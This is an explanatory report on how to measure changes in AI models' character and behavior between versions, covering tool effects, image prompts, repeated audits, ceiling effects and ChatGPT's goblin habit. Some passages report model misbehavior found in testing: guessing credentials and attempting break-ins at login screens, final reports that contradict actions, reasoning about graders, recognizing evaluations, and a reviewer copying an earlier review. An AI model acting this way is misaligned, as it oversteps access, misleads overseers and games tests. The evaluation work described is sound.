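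Every run included tools, so the experiment cannot show what adding tools does. It does show how a score can mix caution with a general reluctance to use tools:

share of runs without a forbidden call = z + (1 − z) × s

Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden tool call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But in 74% of its runs, Claude made no tool call at all. Of the runs in which it did call a tool, only about 23% had no forbidden call. Across all six models, that share ranged from 11% to 24%.

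Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead mostly reflects tool avoidance. That conclusion may be too harsh, because not calling a tool is the right response to a request for forbidden data. Comparing how often each model uses tools for permitted requests would help separate caution from avoidance. DeepSeek V3.2 is a clearer case of avoidance. When the prompt encouraged tool use, its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because the share without any call rose from 7% to 35%.

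| Experiment | Compares tools with no tools? | Same measure in every condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No: advice without tools, transfers with them |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | No: tools always present | Yes: text and calls in every run |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Yes, in stages | No: judge model without tools, call check with them |

### Tools that a question does not need

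In these three experiments, the tools could carry out the harmful request. A product may also give a model tools that don't help with the user's question. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Get in the Way* with 500 easy factual questions. Each model answered every question without a tool and again with a tool from the same subject that could not help. For example, the question of which planet is closest to the sun came with a tool for looking up current astronomical data.

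| Model | Correct without a tool (%) | Correct with an unneeded tool (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

The average fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, often without any tool call. Flash-Lite correctly named an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool present it replied that it could only provide weather information. The researchers ran each question once and give no confidence intervals, but the large drops are far larger than chance would produce in 500 questions. Grok's rise amounts to two questions.

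These questions test knowledge, but the same failure could distort a character probe. If a model with a weather tool declined to comment on the story about Anna and Hannah because it treated its job as limited to what the tool does, a scorer would record a lack of frankness. A careful tester would count such replies separately.

Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction saying that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. Correct answers rose by 28 to 46 points in the four affected models. GPT-OSS, which had barely been affected, used its tool in 72.4% of the cases that needed it, down from 94.4%. A similar line in a product prompt could hide one version's sensitivity to tools and make another version worse at using them.

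An earlier tool call in the conversation also changed the answers. Of the 1,056 answers that models lost when the tool was added, they recovered 410 after a successful call, but they lost 232 others. The average therefore understates how many individual answers changed.

Tools can barely affect a model's results on one test but change them on another. GPT-OSS 20B answered factual questions almost equally well with and without an unneeded tool, but in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, visible tools lowered its refusal rate from 98.1% to 82.6%.

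### The form of a tool call and the result it returns

When a model calls a tool, both the call and its result enter the model's context. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested their effects separately in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two models that write code to crop or process images. In one condition, the researchers kept the call but replaced its result with an empty placeholder. In another, they kept the result but deleted the call. They then checked how often the model got the same questions right or wrong as it did in its normal mode.

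| Agreement with normal tool use (%) | No tools | Result only | Call only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, real-world images | 82.9 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| DeepEyesV2, charts | 83.3 | 85.8 | 90.8 |
| Thyme, real-world images | 92.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Thyme, reading text in images | 95.9 | 99.0 | 96.5 |

For DeepEyesV2, keeping the call preserved the normal pattern better than keeping the result. On ChartQA, one of the three chart tests, its accuracy was 88.1% in normal use, 87.1% with only the call and 80.2% with only the result. But on the chart questions that required reasoning, its accuracy was 45.9% both in normal use and with only the result, and 44.7% with only the call. Thyme stayed slightly closer to normal when it kept the result, but most of its differences were less than a point. Thyme also called tools on relatively few questions, which raises all its agreement figures.

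The models rarely needed tools to get the right answer. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% could also be solved by either the same model without tools or a separate model trained without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96%.

Guo and colleagues measured only correctness, so it is still unknown whether calling a tool changes a model's warmth or frankness. But much of DeepEyesV2's behavior stayed the same when the tool returned an empty result. If a model's tone differs after a web search, a tester therefore can't assume that the retrieved pages caused the change, because the call itself may have.

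### Control conditions for a probe with tools

These results suggest comparing the two versions with the same probe under four conditions. In each, the tester should record every call and score text and actions by the same rule.

The first condition has no tools. The second has inert tools, which look real but do nothing useful. Their descriptions should be about the same length and format as those of the product's tools, and every call should return the same neutral message. Comparing these two conditions shows the effect of the presence of tools, separately from what useful tools contribute. The inert tools should be far from the probe's topic, because Paturi and colleagues found the largest losses where the tool's function was closest to the question.

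In the third condition, both versions have the same working tools, with identical descriptions and permissions. The tester can save one set of results and return it to both versions so that changes to web pages don't affect the scores. In the fourth condition, each version has the tools its own product provides. Only this condition reflects what users receive. These invented scores give the percentage of replies to the story probe that point out the changed name.

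| Invented scores | Old model | New model | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Inert tools | 68 | 70 | +2 |
| Old product's tools for both | 65 | 68 | +3 |
| Each product's own tools | 65 | 60 | −5 |

The new model is 10 points franker than the old one without tools but 5 points less frank in its product, a shift of 15 points. Adding inert tools accounts for 8 of those points. Using the old product's working tools instead reduces the shift by 1 point, and switching to the new product's tools adds another 8. A test with only the first and last conditions would measure the full shift but couldn't show that about half of it comes from the presence of tools of any kind.

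The size of each step can depend on the order in which the tester makes the changes. Here, the old model might also have lost 8 points with the new product's tools. Running it with those tools would show whether it does, and would complete the crossed design for the two tool sets.

Telling the model to use its tools should be a separate condition, because Rodríguez and colleagues found that this instruction can lower refusal much more than visible tools alone do. The tester should put the instruction in the prompt rather than use a setting that forces a tool call, because some models reject that setting.

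### The same moral question as text and as a picture

Images raise a similar problem, with the added difficulty that a model may misread them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tried to separate misreading from a change in judgment. They gave six models moral dilemmas in three forms. The first was a short text. The second was a picture of the scene with a description of the dilemma written in it. For the third, the model described the picture and transcribed the writing, then made its decision from its own text. The total effect of the picture then has two parts:

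picture − text = (own description − text) + (picture − own description)

The first part reflects the longer description and any errors in producing it. The second reflects deciding directly from the picture.

In one set of dilemmas, the model could sacrifice some people to save others, and the researchers varied the numbers on each side. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose the sacrifice about 10% of the time when it would kill ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time when it would kill one to save ten. With pictures, it chose the sacrifice 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. Its average over all the dilemmas could therefore be similar in both formats, even though the numbers influenced its choice only with text. LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed more, from choosing the sacrifice about 10% of the time with text to almost always choosing it with pictures.

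For most models, decisions based on their own descriptions resembled those based on the short text. All six models could also transcribe the writing with more than 95% similarity to the original. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model that can copy the numbers when asked to transcribe them may still overlook them when asked to decide. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like fast human intuition, but it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether a model weighed the numbers differently or never used them. Researchers could check by asking the model, right after it decides, how many people each option would save.

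In dilemmas between moral values, such as loyalty to a friend and fairness, the picture seems to matter less. Most models gave more weight to care and loyalty when they saw the picture, but also when they worked from their own descriptions of it. Part of the shift therefore probably comes from the added detail rather than the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across the three forms than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, so the difference between two models can depend on whether the tester uses text or pictures.

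*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison using *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids. It tested 12 models on a short text dilemma and on a matching scene from the game, and 9 made significantly different choices in the two versions. The game version adds a story, dialogue, a memory of earlier events and screenshots, so this overall difference cannot be attributed to the screenshots.

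Changes in wording alone can have very large effects. In one text dilemma, the model could sacrifice an android to save a human, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 put the human first 94.1% of the time. In another, it would have had to kill an android to get information needed for human safety, and it put humans first 0.8% of the time. Any difference in the story between a text probe and a picture probe could therefore outweigh the effect of the picture.

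Pictures unrelated to the question appear to matter much less. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the largest shift occurred in Gemma-3-4B, a small model. Negative pictures lowered its probability of choosing the moral action by 1.1 points compared with no picture and by 1.6 points compared with neutral pictures. Irrelevant text generally had a larger effect. The models and dilemmas differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so this is only weak evidence that putting the question inside the picture matters more than including a picture.

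These experiments provide little evidence about character. They concern moral dilemmas, many of them about life and death, and don't measure warmth or frankness in ordinary conversation. They also don't compare successive versions of one product, and many of the models are now old. But a tester can use their method to check whether a photographed page changes frankness, by giving each version the story as typed text, as a photograph, and as the version's own transcription of that photograph.

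Suppose a version points out the changed name in 80% of replies to the typed story, 76% of replies to its own transcription and 60% of replies to the photograph. Transcription errors would then explain about 4 points of the 20-point drop. To investigate the other 16, the tester can show the photograph in a new conversation and ask only whether any name changes. If the version finds the change 95% of the time, it can usually read both names, so the low score comes mainly from not looking for the slip or noticing it without mentioning it. If it finds the change only 60% of the time, the photograph has made the slip harder to detect, and the lower score is not evidence that the version is less frank.

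## Audits repeated at each release and probes that reach their ceiling

Most of the experiments described so far ran once, on models from several companies. Developers who repeat a set of tests at every release come closer to measuring how one line of models changes. But they also revise the tests between releases, and new models may all get perfect scores on a test that distinguished older ones.

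### The automated behavioral audit

Anthropic's broadest repeated test is its automated behavioral audit. One language model, the investigator, probes the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the result. In September 2026, Anthropic ran the audit on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The investigators worked from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. These covered attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own, and routine conversations with simulated users. Each model in the comparison went through about 4,100 sessions because two investigators each ran the conversation scenarios.

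The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, change the reasoning setting, insert earlier replies in the model's name and restart the conversation. It can also give the model real tools on an isolated computer. A single session may contain dozens of conversations. The judge then gives the session a score of up to 10 on each of several dozen dimensions. Ten of these dimensions describe character, including warmth (a positive attitude toward the user, even in disagreement), condescension (a superior, lecturing or adversarial stance) and "wet blanket" (an excessively discouraging or moralizing tone).

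The judge scores almost every session on every dimension, so the average for warmth includes sessions in which the simulated user wanted help with a weapon. Anthropic notes that absolute scores partly reflect the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. Even these comparisons may not describe ordinary use, because a new version that became curter only with simulated criminals would get a lower warmth score. A separate average for routine conversations would show that its warmth in them had not changed.

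### What an adaptive investigator leaves uncontrolled

An adaptive investigator can follow up an odd reply or abandon an approach that isn't working, so it can find behavior that nobody thought to write a prompt for. The story about Anna and Hannah, by contrast, tests one situation in one way. But two models that start from the same scenario description don't take the same test, because the investigator chooses the system prompt, tools and reasoning setting, and its choices can depend on how the model has replied.

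Suppose two models are equally warm, each scoring 7 with a friendly system prompt and 5 without one. If the investigator uses the friendly prompt in 80% of sessions with the old model and 40% with the new one, their averages are 6.6 and 5.8. The new model looks 0.8 points colder only because the investigator used the friendly prompt less often with it.

The audit compares how models behave when a particular investigator tests them, starting from particular scenarios. The comparison is fair if both models face the same investigator, but it can't show whether a difference comes from the weights or from one part of the interface. A tester could save the settings and user messages from finished sessions and replay them to both models, but the user's later messages would then respond to answers that the second model never gave. Anthropic has a similar problem when it starts scenarios from real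 sessions, because a transcript produced by one model can be unlike anything a newer model would have written.

### Why earlier models must be rerun

The audit has changed at each of the last three releases detailed in the table. A helpful-only model is a variant with little or no training to refuse harmful requests, so it is less likely to refuse tasks when used as an investigator.

| Audit | Scenarios | Sessions per model | Investigators |
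|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, Opus 4.8 | 1,300 | 2,600 | Mythos Preview; helpful-only Opus 4.7 |
| July 2026, Opus 5 | 1,600 | 3,200 | Helpful-only Opus 4.8; a Mythos model |
| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | 2,100 | 4,100 | Mythos 5; helpful-only Mythos 5 |

Scores from May and September therefore come from different tests. Anthropic avoids this problem within each card by also running the current audit on earlier models. Sometimes the tested model also expands the investigator's options, as when Opus 4.8 introduced a feature that lets the investigator add system messages in the middle of a conversation.

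Replacing the investigator seems to affect the size of the models' scores more than their order. In May, Anthropic found that results from its two investigators generally agreed. Switching between them never turned a significant result in favor of one model into a significant result against it, though a difference could still grow, shrink or lose significance. Both investigators were Claude models, so they may have missed the same things.

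Changing the model that judges transcripts can shift every score. To check for favoritism, Anthropic asks models to grade transcripts of bad behavior, telling them either that Claude wrote the transcript or that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias toward Claude, of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Most of this bias should cancel out when one judge scores two versions of Claude, but not when Claude is compared with another company's model or when new scores are compared with old ones from a different judge.

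Petri, an open-source audit tool, offers a partial check. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute used it to run 346 scenarios on each model. They used investigator models from two companies and judge models from three, and averaged the judges' scores. Opus 4.8 was rated at least as well aligned as Mythos Preview, and better aligned than competing models, on nearly all of the six reported measures. These measures include sycophancy but not warmth or condescension. Petri also simulates all users and tools, which makes realistic sessions harder to produce.

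### Character results from July and September

In September, the judge often rated Mythos 5.1 above its predecessor, Mythos 5, on character, but below Opus 5 on traits such as supporting users' autonomy and acting for their good. Mythos 5.1 was less warm, less fun and more likely to dampen users' enthusiasm than Mythos 5, but it was also less sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same combination when they gave models a prompt requiring accuracy, although the audit doesn't show that the drops in warmth and sycophancy in Mythos 5.1 have a common cause.

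In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was warmer than Mythos 5 but less warm than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also showed slightly more condescension than the other models, though less than its own earlier snapshots. Condescension was a new dimension in that audit, so older cards don't include scores for it.

Combining the two audits would rank Opus 4.8 first for warmth, followed by Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. This ranking is uncertain because the list of scenarios grew by about 500 between July and September, and the added scenarios may favor some models. It would be more reliable if every pair of models had been compared in the same audit. The evidence on discouraging tone is slightly stronger, because Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 in July and better than Mythos 5.1 in September.

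When a judge scores 40 dimensions, about two will show a difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if nothing has changed between the two versions. A tester who cares about warmth should name it in advance or check whether the difference appears again in new sessions.

### The full product with fallback to other models

Anthropic calls the rerouting of risky requests described earlier "fallback". The safety filters that trigger it, called classifiers, can also end a conversation. To test the whole system, Anthropic reran a smaller version of the audit with the classifiers on, using about 720 conversation scenarios. When a classifier blocked Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 took over on cybersecurity and Opus 5 took over on biology and AI research.

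Fallback made the results slightly worse on several dimensions. Anthropic attributes this to the replacement model being less well aligned than Fable 5.1. That explanation fits Opus 4.8 better than Opus 5, which had a slightly better overall score than Mythos 5.1 in the main audit. Opus 5 had shown a similar small decline in July, when its blocked conversations went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic still considers such systems safer than the newer model alone, because the older model is less capable of helping with serious harm.

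The product's score is a mixture:

product score = (1 − q) × selected model's score + q × fallback model's score

where q is the share of the conversation that the fallback model handles. If q is 5% and the two models differ by 1 point in warmth, the product's average moves by 0.05 points. Most users would never notice, but a security researcher whose requests often trigger the classifier could be talking mainly to another model. The audit contains far more borderline requests than ordinary use does, so its results don't estimate either user's experience directly. Anthropic's discussion of the fallback test also concerns misuse and misaligned behavior, so the effect on warmth or condescension is an open question.

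### What a perfect score can establish

A probe reaches its ceiling when scores are so close to 100% success or 0% failure that they no longer distinguish models. Such scores show only that failures are too rare for the probe to detect, and how rare that is depends on the number of trials.

If a model fails independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

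(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the election test described earlier, Mythos 5 gave no harmful replies to 300 harmful prompts, so its true failure rate could be as high as 3/300, or 1%. Mythos 5.1 gave one harmful reply. If both models had a true failure rate of one in 300, a run with no failures would happen 37% of the time, so the two scores are almost no evidence of a change. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

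These trials must also be independent and resemble the situations the tester cares about. Sending the same 300 prompts ten times each would not be enough, because a failure that occurs only with a kind of request missing from those prompts could never appear.

In child safety tests, whether scores reach the ceiling can depend on the interface. With single requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies 99.90% of the time in the bare condition, while Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all scored 100%. Scores were further below the ceiling in longer conversations, but only without the product's system prompt.

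| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately (%) | Bare | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 84 ± 6 | 100 |
| Opus 5 | 86 ± 4 | 99 ± 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88 ± 3 | 96 ± 2 |
| Fable 5 | 88 ± 5 | 98 ± 2 |

The margin for Fable 5.1 in the bare condition implies a sample of about 150 conversations. If Anthropic ran as many on claude.ai, the perfect score there is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%, so it can't be distinguished from the scores of Opus 5 or Fable 5.

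A ceiling can also create an interaction between version and prompt when effects are measured in percentage points. If a product prompt lowers two versions' failure rates from 20% and 10% to almost zero, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 points because neither rate can fall much further.

Scores near the end of a scale may also measure something different. Anthropic observes that very low audit scores for misuse mostly reflect how willing a model is to give slight help, and are a poor measure of how serious that help was. So two versions with nearly identical low scores could still differ in how much harm their rare failures might do.

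### Saturated and retired tests

In July, Anthropic introduced a revised test of how well a model can run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. The test uses helpful-only variants because the finished models refuse the task. By September, Mythos 5.1's variant had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, up from 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5's variant. Anthropic called the test saturated, although these scores were below the maximum and came from the hardest of three levels. A harder version that still used simulated voters could not show whether the model would persuade real people.

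That test measures ability, but probes of careful behavior reach their ceiling too. In one, a model investigates a failing computing job and decides whether to take a machine out of service. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time. The right answer to every problem in the set is to leave the machine alone, so a model that never acted would also get full marks. Opus 4.7 had outscored Mythos 5 for roughly this reason, since it was more hesitant but no more thorough. Harder problems of the same kind would raise the ceiling, but separating thoroughness from hesitation requires some cases in which the machine is broken.

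Developers may also retire a test because it covers too little. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn suite on influence operations, which covered topics such as fake accounts and bot networks. The new suite has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. It adds harmful requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and counts partial help as harmful even if the model stops before finishing.

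A model could score lower on the new suite than its predecessor did on the old one because the requests are harder to recognize, the grading is stricter or the model is less cautious. Running the older model on the new suite would allow a direct comparison between the two models. Connecting the new scores with the old record would require a bridge study. Rescoring saved conversations from the old suite under the new grading rule would separate the effect of stricter grading from the effect of the new requests.

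### Credential misuse and the dilemma of fixed probes

Keeping a test fixed makes versions comparable, but the test may stop covering the situations in which newer models misbehave. Anthropic's figures on credential misuse are an example. They come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards. A classifier flags clear cases of the model using or searching for passwords and other credentials it should not have.

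| Where Anthropic measured credential misuse | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of older training environments | No flagged cases |
| Full training mix, including newer environments | 0.43% of episodes flagged |

Every model in the comparison was below 0.01% on the fixed set. A tester with only those results would conclude that the problem was negligible or even gone. The 0.43% figure contradicts this, but it can't show that Mythos 5.1 is worse than earlier models, because the models trained on different environments. The figure also includes attempts that Mythos 5.1 abandoned or corrected without prompting.

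The newer environments may have given the model more incentive to misbehave. Some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and training rewarded models for guessing one. Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens on systems that had not shown this fault in training. All its production models tried to guess credentials in 100% of runs. This test counts a broader range of behavior than the classifier does, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the absence of flagged cases in the older environments did not mean that the model wouldn't try to guess credentials at a login screen.

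A tester can avoid the dilemma by running older models in the newer environments. Anthropic did this for a different behavior, reasoning about a possible grader during coding tasks. It ran Opus 5 on tasks from Mythos 5.1's training and found that the two models reasoned about a grader at similar rates.

Reporting results for both a fixed set and the full mix also helps, particularly when they agree. Another classifier flags cases where a model's final report contradicts what it did. The rate of flagged cases fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 on shared environments, and from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5 over each model's full mix. A change in the tasks alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement.

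### Harder items and graded scores

When a probe reaches its ceiling, testers usually add harder items and keep some old ones as anchors. The anchors need to be moderately difficult, because an item that every version passes can't be used to relate the old scale to the new one. In the story probe, the tester could keep several slips that some models mention and others overlook, then add stories in which the user is more anxious for praise.

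Choosing the harder items can bias the comparison. If a tester collects prompts that made the old version fail and gives them to both versions, the old one starts at a disadvantage. Gray Swan, which runs competitions to attack AI models, has this problem with a benchmark built from the competitors' attacks. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on it because competitors often tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. For a character probe, the tester could select hard items using models other than the two versions being compared.

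Graded scores can show differences that pass-or-fail scores miss. On the login test, all the models failed when any attempt to guess a password counted as a failure. Anthropic also recorded more serious attempts to break into the system, which Mythos 5.1 made in around 20% of runs. That rate can still rise or fall in later releases. In the story probe, a judge could give different scores to a reply that ignores the changed name, one that mentions it vaguely and one that says it must be fixed before submission.

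However, adding grades leaves more to the judge's discretion. A new judge might reserve the top grade for blunt replies when the old one gave it to tactful ones. Testers who introduce grades should therefore have the same judge score saved replies from both versions, in random order and without labels showing which version wrote them.

### Linking tests through the Epoch Capabilities Index

When many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistician can place them all on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic maintains its own version with internal results and fits it with item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. A common form is

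P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the expected share of correct answers, θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. The scores below are invented and assume that a is 1 for both tests.

| Invented model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 0.00 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 1.39 |
| C | 94 | 80 | 2.77 |

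The old test has a difficulty of 0 and the new one 1.39. On the old test, B leads A by 30 points, but C leads B by only 14 because C is near the ceiling. On the common scale, the two gaps are equal. A later model could skip the old test and still be placed on the scale using its score on the new one. This method serves the same purpose as the linear linking described earlier, but it accounts for scores bunching together near 0% and 100%.

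Anthropic fixes the scale by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. In September, Mythos 5.1 was estimated at 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Opus 5 was at 160.73 and Mythos 5 at 159.46, with similarly wide intervals. Linking puts these neighboring versions on one scale but doesn't clearly separate them. Anthropic also refits the whole index whenever it adds models and evaluations, which shifts the values of older models slightly, so a comparison between two versions should use values from the same fit.

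This method suits abilities because a model that solves hard problems will usually solve easier ones too, so one number can predict many of its scores. Character traits may not be ordered this way. A model might be warm with a grieving user and cold toward a proud novelist, while its successor is the reverse. Neither model would be warmer in general, and a single value of θ would hide the change.

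People also disagree about which direction of change in a character trait is better. More warmth can become flattery, whereas more correct answers are an improvement on almost any test of ability. Mythos 5.1 was less warm and less sycophantic than its predecessor, so an overall character index could rise or fall depending on how its designer weighted each trait.

Linking may still work for a narrow behavior with a natural order of difficulty, such as maintaining a correct criticism after the user objects once, three times or five times. If nearly every model that holds out against five objections also holds out against one, the items form a usable scale. A tester should check this in several models before linking the scores. If two versions swap ranks between mild and strong pressure, it is better to report the results for each level of pressure separately.

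### When a model can recognize the test

A probe whose scores are far from its ceiling can still become less informative because newer models recognize it as a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found that every model it tested could reliably tell its evaluation scenarios from real use when asked. UK AISI had made its harness more realistic in work with earlier models, but the tasks themselves still made the evaluations recognizable.

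The institute also made synthetic copies of real tasks and asked models to tell the two apart. Anthropic published the results in May and a rerun with new prompts in July.

| Correctly told real from synthetic data (%) | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 68 | 72 |
| Opus 4.8 | 79 | 86 |
| Opus 5 | not tested | 95 |

Opus 4.8 was better at this than Opus 4.7 in both months, and Opus 5 was better still. The July scores came from pairs, in which guessing would be right half the time. UK AISI attributes the higher scores in July to prompts that brought out the ability better, although it had also tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 in May and the released model in July. Opus 5 scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.8 did in May, but only 9 points higher than Opus 4.8 did in July.

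Suppose two versions are equally frank, pointing out the changed name 90% of the time when they believe they are being tested and 60% of the time otherwise. If the old version recognizes the probe as a test in 40% of runs and the new one in 80%, they score 72% and 84%, a 12-point improvement that users would not see.

The institute's percentages can't be used directly as the recognition rates in this calculation, because they measure what a model can do when asked to look for signs of a test. When it wasn't asked, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs of the main sabotage evaluation. It may have noticed in other runs without saying so, and noticing doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

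Raising a probe's ceiling can make it easier for a model to recognize the probe as a test. UK AISI suspects that models identify its evaluations partly because the stakes are higher than in ordinary work. Adding an improbable crisis to the story probe might therefore raise its ceiling but also reveal that it is a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had more trouble recognizing audit sessions that consisted mostly of real transcripts with a few synthetic turns added. Building hard items from real conversations is therefore a better option, if the users' privacy can be protected.

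### Exposure to test items

Training can spoil anchor items even if they are kept secret, because practice on similar tasks can raise a new version's score. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was impressed by Mythos 5.1's results on a task that involves training a small language model quickly, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the model's training for similar tasks.

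Tools can expose a model to old answers even if it wasn't trained on them. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review its assessment of Opus 4.8, the model had access to internal messages. Unless told to avoid those messages, it found information about Claude's earlier review of Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one. A character probe that allows web search has the same weakness if its scenarios or model answers are online.

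To check for exposure, a tester can write fresh items that match the published ones in subject and difficulty, then give both sets to both versions. If the new version improved by 15 points on the published stories but only 2 on the fresh ones, familiarity with the published stories is a likely explanation. To look for training on similar tasks, the tester can have some of the fresh items test the same trait in a different setting, such as a flawed business plan. The check works only if the old scores are below the ceiling, since a model that already scores 100% can't show any benefit from having seen the items.

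## What products in use reveal about changes of character

Conversations with real users show how a model behaves outside tests, which it may recognize as tests, and they cover far more situations than any set of probes. But the developer keeps changing the weights and the interface, and users change what they ask, so when a new habit appears, someone has to work out afterwards which change caused it.

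### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

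The habit of mentioning goblins became more common and easier to locate with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality, a playful and enthusiastic mentor, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many goblin mentions on average as other ChatGPT responses.

These figures alone can't show that the personality was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI found better evidence in its records of reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. It compared answers to the same task, so users' interests can't explain the differences in score. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins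 than to answers that didn't.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. All personalities use the same weights, and the prompt is only extra input, so a change that makes goblins more likely after one prompt can make them more likely after others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given texts. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. OpenAI did not report a training run without those examples, so how much of the habit came from the loop is unknown.

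Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately produced a similar habit. They trained two small open-weight models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts at a time, then tested each trained model under the other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training. Across four behaviors, including sycophancy, habits tended to be more confined to their training prompt when that prompt had moved the model's internal state further from its default (correlation 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). These models learned by imitation instead of from rewards, so the results can't be used to predict how far the Nerdy habit should have spread.

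Goblin mentions spread unevenly across ChatGPT's personalities. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the change for each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

The newer version mentioned goblins more often than the older one under four personalities and less often under two. These changes were much less even than the nearly equal growth OpenAI saw in training. However, the table compares whole releases, and users chose their own personalities, so some of the unevenness may come from differences in what they asked.

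### Another prompt over the same habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in the replies of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI attributes this drop to the retirement, not to retraining. Based on the earlier shares, the rate of goblin mentions across ChatGPT would fall by about 66% with no change in the weights if former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else.

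OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model launched without a Nerdy personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt it began under.

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex's system prompt. The instruction, published by Willison (2026), bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." A tester who counted goblins only in Codex might conclude that OpenAI had trained the habit out of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can compare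 the same weights with and without it. The post gives no counts for either condition.

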